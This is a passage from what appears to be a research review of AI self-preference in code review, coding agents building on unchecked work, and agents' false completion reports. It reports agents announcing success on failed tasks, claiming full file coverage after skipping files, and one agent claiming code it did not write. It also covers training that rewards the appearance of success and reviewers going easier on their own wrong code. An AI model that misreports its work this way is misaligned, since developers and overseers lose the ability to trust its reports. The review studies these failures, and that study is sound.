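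Some judges could tell two models' code apart but attributed it to the wrong model. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 7.8% of the time when the alternative was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judge must have distinguished the two in some way. Opus included a docstring, a written description at the top of a function, in just 7 of 257 solutions, whereas Claude Haiku included one in 98% of its solutions. The judge may have associated all Claude models with documented code, or may have attributed the more polished solution to the model with the better reputation.

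An earlier version of the named-author prompt made judges look far more capable. Barkhordar and Thapa had shuffled the two solutions, but the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order, so the first name was always Solution A's author. Eight of ten runs scored between 86% and 99%. The other two scored 20% and 31%, apparently because those judges applied the pattern backwards. The researchers discarded the runs and randomised the name order separately, after which no judge scored above 82%.

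### What normalising the code removed

The one clear self-preference in the blind task was Claude Haiku's, against DeepSeek. To separate partiality from a fair opinion about which code was better, Barkhordar and Thapa had both authors judge the same pairs and calculated

Δ = P(Claude's solution chosen | Claude judges) − P(Claude's solution chosen | DeepSeek judges).

Claude chose its own solution 75.2% of the time, and DeepSeek chose Claude's 64.2% of the time. The difference between these rates, Δ, was 11 percentage points. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels out any shared opinion that Claude's solutions are better. Gemini, a neutral judge, chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time, close to DeepSeek's rate, so the difference came from Claude. Δ was just as large when both solutions passed their tests or both failed.

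Much of this preference was for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, even though the prompt told judges to ignore comments and docstrings unless they affected correctness. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it had written neither. Claude showed no preference for its own code over that of Gemini, which also documents its code.

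Barkhordar and Thapa then normalised the code automatically. They removed docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects), standardised the formatting, and renamed local variables to *v0*, *v1* and so on. Every solution from the five main models that had passed its tests still passed. After normalisation, Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Gemini. Δ fell to 4.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero with the remaining 184 pairs, so a smaller bias may have survived.

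Recognition mostly disappeared too. The researchers repeated twelve of the pair and named-author tests, and ten results were between 44% and 58%, none significantly different from chance. The other two followed differences in length that remained after normalisation. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 82% to 45%, although picking the longer solution would still have scored 85%, so GPT-5 had probably been relying on documentation rather than length itself.

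The normalised code still contained plenty of information about its author. A simple statistical classifier, trained on short sequences of characters from labelled examples, picked the right author in 93% to 96% of the pairs that included GPT-5, and in 58% to 83% of the others. The prompted models didn't use this information. The classifier had some advantage because the models weren't given examples of each author's code, though a model that could recognise its own style wouldn't need them.

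### Long code and unnoticed familiarity

These results are strong evidence against one version of the recognition hypothesis, in which a model recognises a short program as its own and therefore judges it leniently. But the main models' solutions to the problems used for the pair tests averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A patch to a real project offers more chances for a model's habits to show, such as how it splits up functions or handles errors. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on code rose with length, from an *R* of 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's programs to 5.32 for the longest. They attribute this to longer programs being harder to evaluate, but longer programs may also be easier to recognise.

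Stronger models may also be better at recognising their own code. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among Barkhordar and Thapa's main five, and it is now more than a year old. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80%, which suggests that some large models notice more, but without a control for length it is hard to say how much of those scores is due to recognition.

Familiarity could still explain the bias because it doesn't depend on what a model can report. A model may answer "no" when asked whether it wrote a function and still rate the function highly because every line is what it would have written. Barkhordar and Thapa didn't measure perplexity, and their normalisation probably affected it, since names like *v0* are unusual in any model's code. The loss of Claude Haiku's preference after normalisation is therefore as consistent with familiarity as with a simple preference for docstrings.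 GPT-6.1 Sol's higher scores for its own family's unlabelled texts are also consistent with familiarity.

Neither account fully explains Khullar and colleagues' results. Familiarity with a patch should also raise its rating in a user turn, but they found little leniency there. Familiarity could still matter if it only takes effect in the model's own turn, where the model might check a line less carefully if it would have written the same line itself. Measuring the perplexity of each patch in both positions would test this, but nobody seems to have done so on code.

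### Rewriting the text before review

If superficial habits cause self-preference, changing them should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each judge compared its own answer and explanation with another model's, only one of which was correct. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising it and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Judges reacted more strongly to changes in their own answers than to changes in other models' answers, which suggests that any loss of quality from the synonyms doesn't fully explain the effect.

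The benefit of disguising answers is hard to interpret, because some of these judges may never have had a self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three models on the same kind of question, the preference for their own wrong answers disappeared in two of them and fell from 35.3% to 6.5 points in the third, Llama 4 Scout. If a judge picks its own wrong answer mainly because it finds the question hard, disguising the answer doesn't address the cause.

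Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but self-recognition and the preference for wrong answers both increased. With no difference in style, the judge seems to have chosen the answer whose content it agreed with. The equivalent in code review would be an error that the writer and reviewer share, which changing the code's style would not fix.

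Code is easy to normalise without changing what the program does. Researchers have already proposed normalising code when one copy of a model monitors another for sabotage, because it can destroy hidden messages between the two. But normalisation leaves differences in length that models can still respond to, and it deletes comments that may explain why a strange-looking line is necessary. Barkhordar and Thapa measured whether it removed bias but didn't test whether it helped reviewers find bugs. A team could keep the comments for the main review and use a normalised copy only to check whether the verdict changes.

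## How agents build on and report their own unchecked work

When a coding agent reports a task as done, the developer often sends the next request without checking the work, and the agent builds on that work, including any mistakes in it. Cuadron and Gupta released BOBA-Bench in November 2026 to measure what happens to those mistakes.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a run of commits (saved changes) in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. The new tests serve as the hidden tests. A language model wrote each specification from them without access to the developers' solution, and three models from different families had to agree that the specification covered the behaviour the tests require.

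The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. It edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. The hidden tests then grade the submission, but the agent never learns the result, and the next request follows either way. A chain is complete if the code passes all of the chain's hidden tests after request 20.

Ten models completed between 66% and 84% of the requests, but only 51% of the chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%), and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the fewest (39%).

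Much of this fall is expected, because an agent with 20 chances to fail will often fail at least once, even if its earlier mistakes do no harm. If *h* is the chance that an agent with no mistakes so far makes one on the next request, its chance of completing all 20 requests without a mistake is (1 − *h*)<sup>20</sup>. For Opus 5.5, *h* is about 2.8%, which predicts that 57% of chains will be faultless, and the actual figure was 56%. The prediction was within three percentage points for all ten models. The gap between the success rates for requests and chains therefore doesn't show that one mistake leads to another.

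The request figures also understate how well the agents handle new work, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request is failing. Agents made a new mistake on 8.6% of requests, and on another 18.3% the only failures were from earlier requests. Agents seldom went back to fix old failures, and only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

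In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first mistake broke something that had worked before, usually a feature the same agent had built a few requests earlier. Claude Fable 5 did this in a Python library called lkml. It had followed two early requests to print certain names without a colon after them, but the project still contained older tests that required the colon. A later request, handled in a new conversation, was only for a new function for lists. The agent saw the older tests fail and confirmed that they had failed before its edit. It then added the colon so that every visible test passed, which undid its own correct work. As with the decorators in cleo, the agent trusted its earlier code too little.

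Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. A model re-ran the doubtful cases and found that in about 17% of all failures, the hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. But in 96% of the cases, another model or another attempt passed the same request.

### Authorship and verification

To find out what makes later requests fail, Cuadron and Gupta varied who had written the underlying code and whether it had passed the hidden tests.

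In the authorship comparison, eleven models started from code that passed every earlier request. Either the model had written the code itself, retrying until it got each request right, or the developers had. Each model attempted the same next request eight times from each starting point. The models' success rates on their own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, averaging one point lower. For eight of the eleven, the difference could be chance.

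Two features of the design favour a small gap. The comparison covers only the points an agent could reach with everything correct, so it leaves out the projects and stages where the agent struggled most. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after seeing results from them. In each, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own code but passed when it built on the developers' code. They concluded that the tests depended on details of the developers' code that the specifications didn't mention. That is a fair reason to drop a test, but dropping these chains removed the kind of case that the comparison counts.

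Older models show a larger gap. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of functions in real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then did a further task that built on either the rewritten code or the human original. The study tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

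Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest predictors were small changes in how the code validated inputs and handled errors. The existing tests had not caught these changes, so part of the apparent disadvantage of agent authorship may come from behaviour that nobody had checked.

BOBA-Bench measures that harm more directly. Cuadron and Gupta took cases where an agent had submitted a request as complete but its code failed the hidden tests, and let the agent continue to the next request. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the earlier mistake wasn't counted twice. The table shows how often the next request failed.

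| Model | After verified work | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not tested |

After a single unnoticed mistake, the average failure rate rose by 18 points, from 9% to 27%. Some of that rise occurs because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. Having the same model attempt the same requests from the developers' code removes this difference and leaves gaps of about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The gap for Fable 5 could be due to chance. The reasoning settings for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 differed between the two conditions, so the exact sizes of their gaps are less certain.

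The gap was still 14 to 26 points even when the next request didn't touch the code from the failed one. These subsets are small and their intervals are wide, but the results suggest that the known mistake is only part of the problem. Code with one unnoticed mistake may well contain other flaws that no test has exposed.

In these runs, the whole chain took place in one conversation, so the agent could still see that it had written the faulty code and declared it finished. Cuadron and Gupta also started new conversations on the same broken code with three models, which should have reduced failures if seeing this history made the agent trust the code. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 failed about as often as before, and Fable 5 failed 4 points more often. Removing the signs of authorship from the context therefore did not reduce failures on the next request.

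BOBA-Bench's experiments measure the harm from misplaced trust in unchecked code, but they don't show that agents favour their own code. In the main benchmark, nothing tells the agent that it wrote the code it is building on, and nobody asks it to check that code. A developer who joins a project also tends to assume that the existing features, which others wrote, work. To attribute any of the harm to authorship bias, an experimenter would also have to give the agent broken code that someone else wrote, which BOBA-Bench doesn't do.

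### Broken code from another model

The closest thing to this missing control is *SWE-Residual* (2026), published a month earlier by Li, Liu and colleagues. They collected 198 failed attempts that DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models had submitted as complete. They gave each attempt to a different model with the original request, without mentioning that anyone had worked on it before. The same models also attempted the tasks from the untouched starting point. The table shows their success rates on the 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

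| Model | From the untouched code | From another model's failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Every model did much worse when it started from a failed attempt than when it started from the untouched code, even though the median failed attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to acceptance bias, in which the agent lets the existing work define what remains to be done and doesn't check it against the request. All the agents looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started over. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start, although the same models passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they began from the untouched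 code.

Agents were especially bad at noticing what the earlier model had left out. In 40% to 48% of runs that started from the untouched code, they edited at least one file the earlier model had overlooked. That fell to 7% to 15% when they started from the model's failed attempt, although they often opened those files.

In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected another model's unfinished encryption package, ran the package's tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing any files. In its final message, it wrote, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Gemini had written none of the code that it accepted and claimed as its own.

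Agents also build on broken code they didn't write, so authorship bias isn't needed to explain the failures in BOBA-Bench. Likewise, in the earlier search experiments, agents followed a dead end just as readily when notes attributed it to a previous assistant. Accepting the inherited changes wasn't necessarily careless, because they appeared as unsaved edits in the project and could easily have been the user's own work, which a cautious agent has good reason not to delete.

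The experiment can't show whether agents accept even more when the broken code is their own, because none of the five models continued from its own failed attempt. The nearest comparison uses failed attempts by another model of the same family, with the study's two benchmarks combined. Qwen-3.8-Flash's solve rate fell 19.3 points when it continued from another Qwen model's work and 19.0 points when it continued from DeepSeek's. GLM-5.3-Flash's solve rate fell 30.5 points on another GLM model's work, 45.6 on DeepSeek's and 47.0 on Qwen's. However, GLM-5.3-Flash solved only 33.3% of the GLM tasks from the untouched code, so its solve rate on them couldn't have fallen much further than it did, to 2.8%.

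These figures show no clear family preference, but they are too rough to rule one out. Comparing how a model treats its own failed attempt and another model's equally flawed attempt at the same request would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Final reports compared with the record

A silent miss can be an honest mistake, since an agent whose tests all pass may have no sign that anything is wrong. But an agent can also report something that its records contradict. Several audits in 2026 looked for such reports by comparing agents' claims with their tool-use logs or with the final state of the system they worked on.

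*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A database shows whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by announcing success. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In those runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

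False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, compared with 45% to 48% in the other two areas. The simulated customer in telecom tasks can also check the state of the system, so an agent's mistakes may be less likely to go unnoticed. But telecom is the only area in the benchmark where the customer can do this, and it also differs from the other two in other ways.

Advani also analysed AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Agents recorded an outcome in 1,879 failed runs, and in 76% of those they recorded success. These agents used models from the GPT-4o generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

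Confident reports misled other models too. Five judge models, all from 2024 or 2025, read tau2-bench transcripts and tried to separate false successes from real ones. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani examined the scores of three judges more closely and found that they rated runs ending in confident language as more complete, regardless of the actual outcome.

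In these customer-service tasks, the agent may believe its own announcement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) left less room for honest error by testing agents' claims about what they had done, which they could check against their own context. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review a collection of files that fits within each model's context, for instance in a security audit or before a software release. A file counts as read if the agent, or another agent working for it, saw at least one line that appears nowhere else in the collection.

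Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 53% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and disclosed that the review was partial in only 20%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest disclosure rate of the twelve models, but in 59% of its incomplete reviews it still claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figure was 96%.

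Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew that something might be missing. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary tasks, because the researchers designed the file collections to make a thorough review demanding, and simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

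In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. They compared each report with the record of the work before it and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Their definition includes claims that go beyond the evidence as well as false ones, so a report that calls a fix "verified" after an irrelevant test would count even if the fix works.

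Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. The rest were misreported observations, claims that the cited evidence didn't support, and faulty technical explanations.

Models also give up correct answers under pressure, so a retraction alone would be weak evidence that a claim was false. The researchers checked the claims against the record and set aside 56 more that they couldn't resolve. Every case began with a user's challenge, so the sample probably favours false claims that a user can spot, such as a claim that a feature works when it still doesn't.

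In one of these sessions, a developer reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the same errors came back because the agent's code threw away every database command, as each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, so only running the program, not checking the agent's actions, revealed that the claimed result was false. On average, resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

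The audits' headline percentages aren't comparable, because each is a share of something different:

| Source of the reports | What the claims were compared with | Reports that overstated the work | As a share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Final state of a database | 36% of failed runs | 6% |
| AppWorld | Automated checks of the apps' final state | 76% of failed runs with a recorded outcome | Not reported |
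| OverclaimBench | Files that the agent had seen | 53% of incomplete reviews | 36% |
| Real developer sessions | Record of the session | Not separated by outcome | 37%, including other unfaithful claims |

The last column shows how much the task matters. Most tau2-bench runs succeed, so few can end in a false announcement, whereas most OverclaimBench runs leave something unread. To judge how far to trust a report, a developer needs the rate for tasks of similar difficulty, because a model's average over easy tasks will make its reports on hard tasks look more reliable than they are.

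AI labs describe the same problem in their system cards, which report how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does part of a job for the main agent. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

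Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs of six Claude and GPT models. Agents that had to use subagents covered more files. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that passes on a subagent's unchecked claim over-trusts work it didn't do itself, which again suggests a problem broader than authorship bias.

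### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. Reinforcement learning often gives an agent one score for a whole attempt. If the grader checks only the final answer, a confident summary of half-finished work can score as well as an accurate report of finished work, and better than admitting that part is missing. This makes little difference on easy tasks, which the agent can complete and report accurately, but on long, tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

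They describe two ways this could produce false reports. The grader may fail to spot false claims during training and so reward them directly. Alternatively, the agent may never make false claims during training because the tasks are easy enough to finish. In that case, training rewards the agent equally whether its goal is to finish the work or to report that it has finished, and the difference appears only on harder tasks.

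Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The most direct support they cite is OpenAI's account of why o3, a reasoning model from 2025, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing the false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

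The later GPT-5.6 models nevertheless claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This may be because learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit skipping part of a possible one. Model graders could add to the problem. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions. It learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate.

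Training of this kind can't explain every silent miss, because an agent may lack evidence that its code is wrong. In BOBA-Bench, a passing run of the agent's own tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. But in at least 14% of the 300 silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had already appeared in the agent's test output, and its last mention there showed a failure. The agent still submitted the work as complete.

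If rewards for apparent success are the main cause, an agent should overstate any work it has to report as complete, whoever did it. Under authorship bias, it should describe the same record more accurately when the record is another agent's. None of these audits gave a model another agent's record to report on, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

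## Blind reviews of a model's own code and other models' code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models go easier on their own mistakes by having the ten models they ran on BOBA-Bench review their own code and other models' code under identical conditions. The reviewers weren't told which model wrote the code, so any special leniency toward their own had to come from the code itself or from how they read the task.

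### Ten models review ten authors

For each of the ten models, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 of its implementations that had failed hidden tests, either because the new behaviour was wrong or because existing behaviour had broken. They paired each with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Every review began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the project with identifying details removed from its history. The reviewer could write and run tests before accepting the implementation, rejecting it or abstaining.

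| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
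| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

The last column is the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one. GLM-5.3-Flash has a negative *J* partly because about one in twenty of its reviews ended without a verdict, which lowers *J* for both kinds of code.

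The reviewers differed widely in how readily they accepted code, but hardly at all in how well they told correct code from wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of them, but even its approval is weak evidence that code is correct. If 75% of incoming code is correct, about 78% of the code Opus 5.5 accepts is correct. The GPT models caught far more wrong code than the others, but only because they rejected about half of all the code they reviewed.

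The verdicts also depended more on the request than on the code. GPT-6 Astra told 8.6% of pairs apart correctly and, judging by its *J*, got about another 7% the wrong way round. It gave both implementations the same verdict in the other 84%. Given its overall rates, it would have told about 25% of pairs apart by chance if its verdicts on the two had been unrelated.

Running tests didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but even Opus 5.5's tests rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in only 12.8% of cases.

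Some of the accepted code that was labelled wrong may have been correct, since faulty hidden tests caused about 17% of failures in the main benchmark. If the same share applied here, a perfect reviewer would still score a *J* of about 0.83. Other implementations met the current request and broke only older behaviour, which a reviewer focused on the new specification may not have checked.

Agents can review much better than this when the programs are short. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 programs from HumanEval, a collection of small Python exercises. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, for a *J* of 0.82. BOBA-Bench's low scores therefore apply to reviews of changes to whole projects, where the author had already missed the mistakes.

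### Easier on their own code, right or wrong

The three GPT reviewers treated their own code very differently from everyone else's. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other authors'. They also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of others'. Cuadron and Gupta give these results as ranges, but each reviewer's averages over all ten authors narrow them down to approximate figures for each model:

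| Reviewer | Whose code | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Its own | 82% | 14% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | Others' | 52% | 45% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 | Its own | 74% | 31% | −0.05 |
| GPT-6.1 | Others' | 38% | 60% | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its own | 68% | 34% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Others' | 37% | 61% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6's acceptance rate was about 30 points higher for its own code than for other models' code, whether the code was right or wrong, and its *J* stayed the same. The other two models show nearly the same pattern. Their *J* is slightly lower on their own code, but with 109 pairs each, chance could easily produce a difference that small. All three models were more lenient toward their own code, but they could barely tell right code from wrong code regardless of which model wrote it.

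A stricter threshold would normally correct such a shift, but these reviewers can barely tell correct code from wrong code. If a team made GPT-5.6 as strict with its own code as it is with other models' code, the model would catch 30 percentage points more of the wrong code but also reject 31 points more of the correct code.

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors' wrong code. Even if it accepted all of its own correct code, its *J* on its own code could be no higher than 0.09, compared with 0.15 overall. Unlike the GPT models, it was probably worse at telling right from wrong in its own code. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 accepted more of their own wrong code than of other authors', by about 5 and 4 percentage points respectively. For the other four reviewers, the differences were within five points and could be due to chance. But those four accepted more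 than 90% of all wrong code, so their acceptance rates for their own wrong code could not have been much higher.

A comparison between a reviewer's own code and other authors' code also changes the code under review. Perhaps GPT models write code that any reviewer would find more convincing, or fail on requests where mistakes are harder to see. To correct for this, let *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the share of author *j*'s wrong code that reviewer *i* accepts. The leniency that is specific to reviewer *i*'s own code is then

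*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*a*<sub>*ii*</sub> − average of *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>) − (average of *a*<sub>*ki*</sub> − average of *a*<sub>*kj*</sub>),

where *j* runs over the other authors and *k* over the other reviewers. The second bracket measures how much more readily everyone else accepts that author's wrong code. If other reviewers accepted GPT-6.1's wrong code 10 points more often than the rest, 10 of its 36 points would reflect the code and 26 would be specific to GPT-6.1 as a reviewer. The differences reported above don't include this correction. Cuadron and Gupta do describe the GPT reviewers as strict with every author but themselves. If that covers the other GPT models too, a general quality of GPT-written code can't explain the result.

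The choice of requests is another difficulty, because a model's own wrong code always comes from requests that it got wrong at least once, while other authors' wrong code may come from requests that it finds easy. Roytburg and colleagues showed that, for judges in general, much of what looks like self-preference arises because judges are unsure about the questions they failed. This uncertainty could lead a reviewer to raise fewer objections to both implementations in a pair, which is the pattern in the GPT figures.

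### How a shared error passes review

A model can also approve its own mistakes without favoring its own code. If a new session of the same model reviews the invoice function and misreads the rounding rule in the same way, it will also expect 3.05 and accept the function, even if it checks carefully.

A model that misreads a specification when writing code may misread it the same way when reviewing, which would explain why it accepts more of its own wrong code. Shared interpretation could also explain why it accepts more of its own correct code. Specifications leave choices open, and a model reviewing its own code would probably make the same choices again. Another author's correct code may make different choices, which a strict reviewer can mistake for errors.

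A related test provides some direct evidence that models infer requirements that these specifications don't state. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone, then ran those tests on the developers' correct code. That code passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's test suites, compared with 56% of Fable 5's, which fits GPT-5.6's tendency to reject correct work. But the code also passed only 36% of Kimi K3's suites, and Kimi K3 rarely rejected correct code as a reviewer, so a model that reads extra requirements into a specification doesn't always reject correct code for failing to meet them.

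Shared errors make a review less effective. Suppose 75% of an agent's code is correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of correct code and 30% of wrong code. Of 1,000 submissions, the reviewer accepts 675 that are correct and 75 that are wrong, so 90% of accepted submissions are correct, compared with 75% of all submissions.

Now suppose that 60% of the wrong submissions contain an error that the reviewer shares and so always misses, while it still misses 30% of the rest. The share of wrong code that passes is

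*m* = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72.

The reviewer now accepts 180 wrong submissions along with the 675 correct ones, so only 79% of the submissions it accepts are correct. Its *J* has fallen from 0.60 to 0.18, although it is just as good as before at finding the errors it doesn't share.

Repeating the review doesn't help much. If the errors were independent, requiring a second acceptance would raise confidence from 90% to 96%. With the shared errors, a second reviewer of the same kind raises it only from 78.9% to 79.3%, because both reviewers miss the same 150 submissions. A team that counts approvals would therefore overestimate how much evidence the second one adds.

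The 60% is an assumption, and BOBA-Bench can't supply the true figure. The benchmark probably understates the problem, because every wrong implementation in the review came from a request that the same model got right in another attempt. This pairing controls for the author and the request, but it excludes requests that a model misreads every time, and a reviewer built on the same model is most likely to share those misreadings.

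### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice questions. It examined how 71 models answered 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

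Some agreement is luck, which can be removed by dividing the excess by the largest possible excess:

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 0.34 for the other leaderboard. If 40% of errors in the review example were shared instead of 60%, an acceptance would raise confidence to 82%. These figures are only a rough guide for code, because a program can be wrong in countless ways, not just the few that a multiple-choice question offers.

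Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The errors that strong models still make may cluster on questions that have one very tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key.

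They also showed how shared errors can look like self-preference. They used a judge model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers earned credit when they matched the judge's own. The judge never saw the other models' writing, so it couldn't have recognised or preferred a familiar style.

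Adding more models doesn't necessarily remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

For code, researchers can compare the tests that two programs fail. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. If two programs fail *F<sub>i</sub>* and *F<sub>j</sub>* of *T* tests, and the failures are unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail is

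*E* = *F<sub>i</sub>* *F<sub>j</sub>* / *T*.

If two programs each fail 5 of the same 20 tests, they should share 1.25 failures on average by chance. Sharing 4 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above that. Nogueira and colleagues found an average excess of 3.4 standard deviations on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and 2.0 on ordinary inputs.

The failures of two programs by the same model overlapped more than those of two programs by different models, by 0.4 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 0.8 on edge cases. This overlap also made majority voting less effective. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five from the same model achieved 24%.

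In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the measures differ. Two programs can fail different tests because of the same fault, and Nogueira and colleagues often found this when they inspected the code by hand. Their contest problems also have exact specifications, so the study provides little evidence about the ambiguous requests that a reviewer and an author are most likely to interpret the same way.

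### A mistake about circles

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages.

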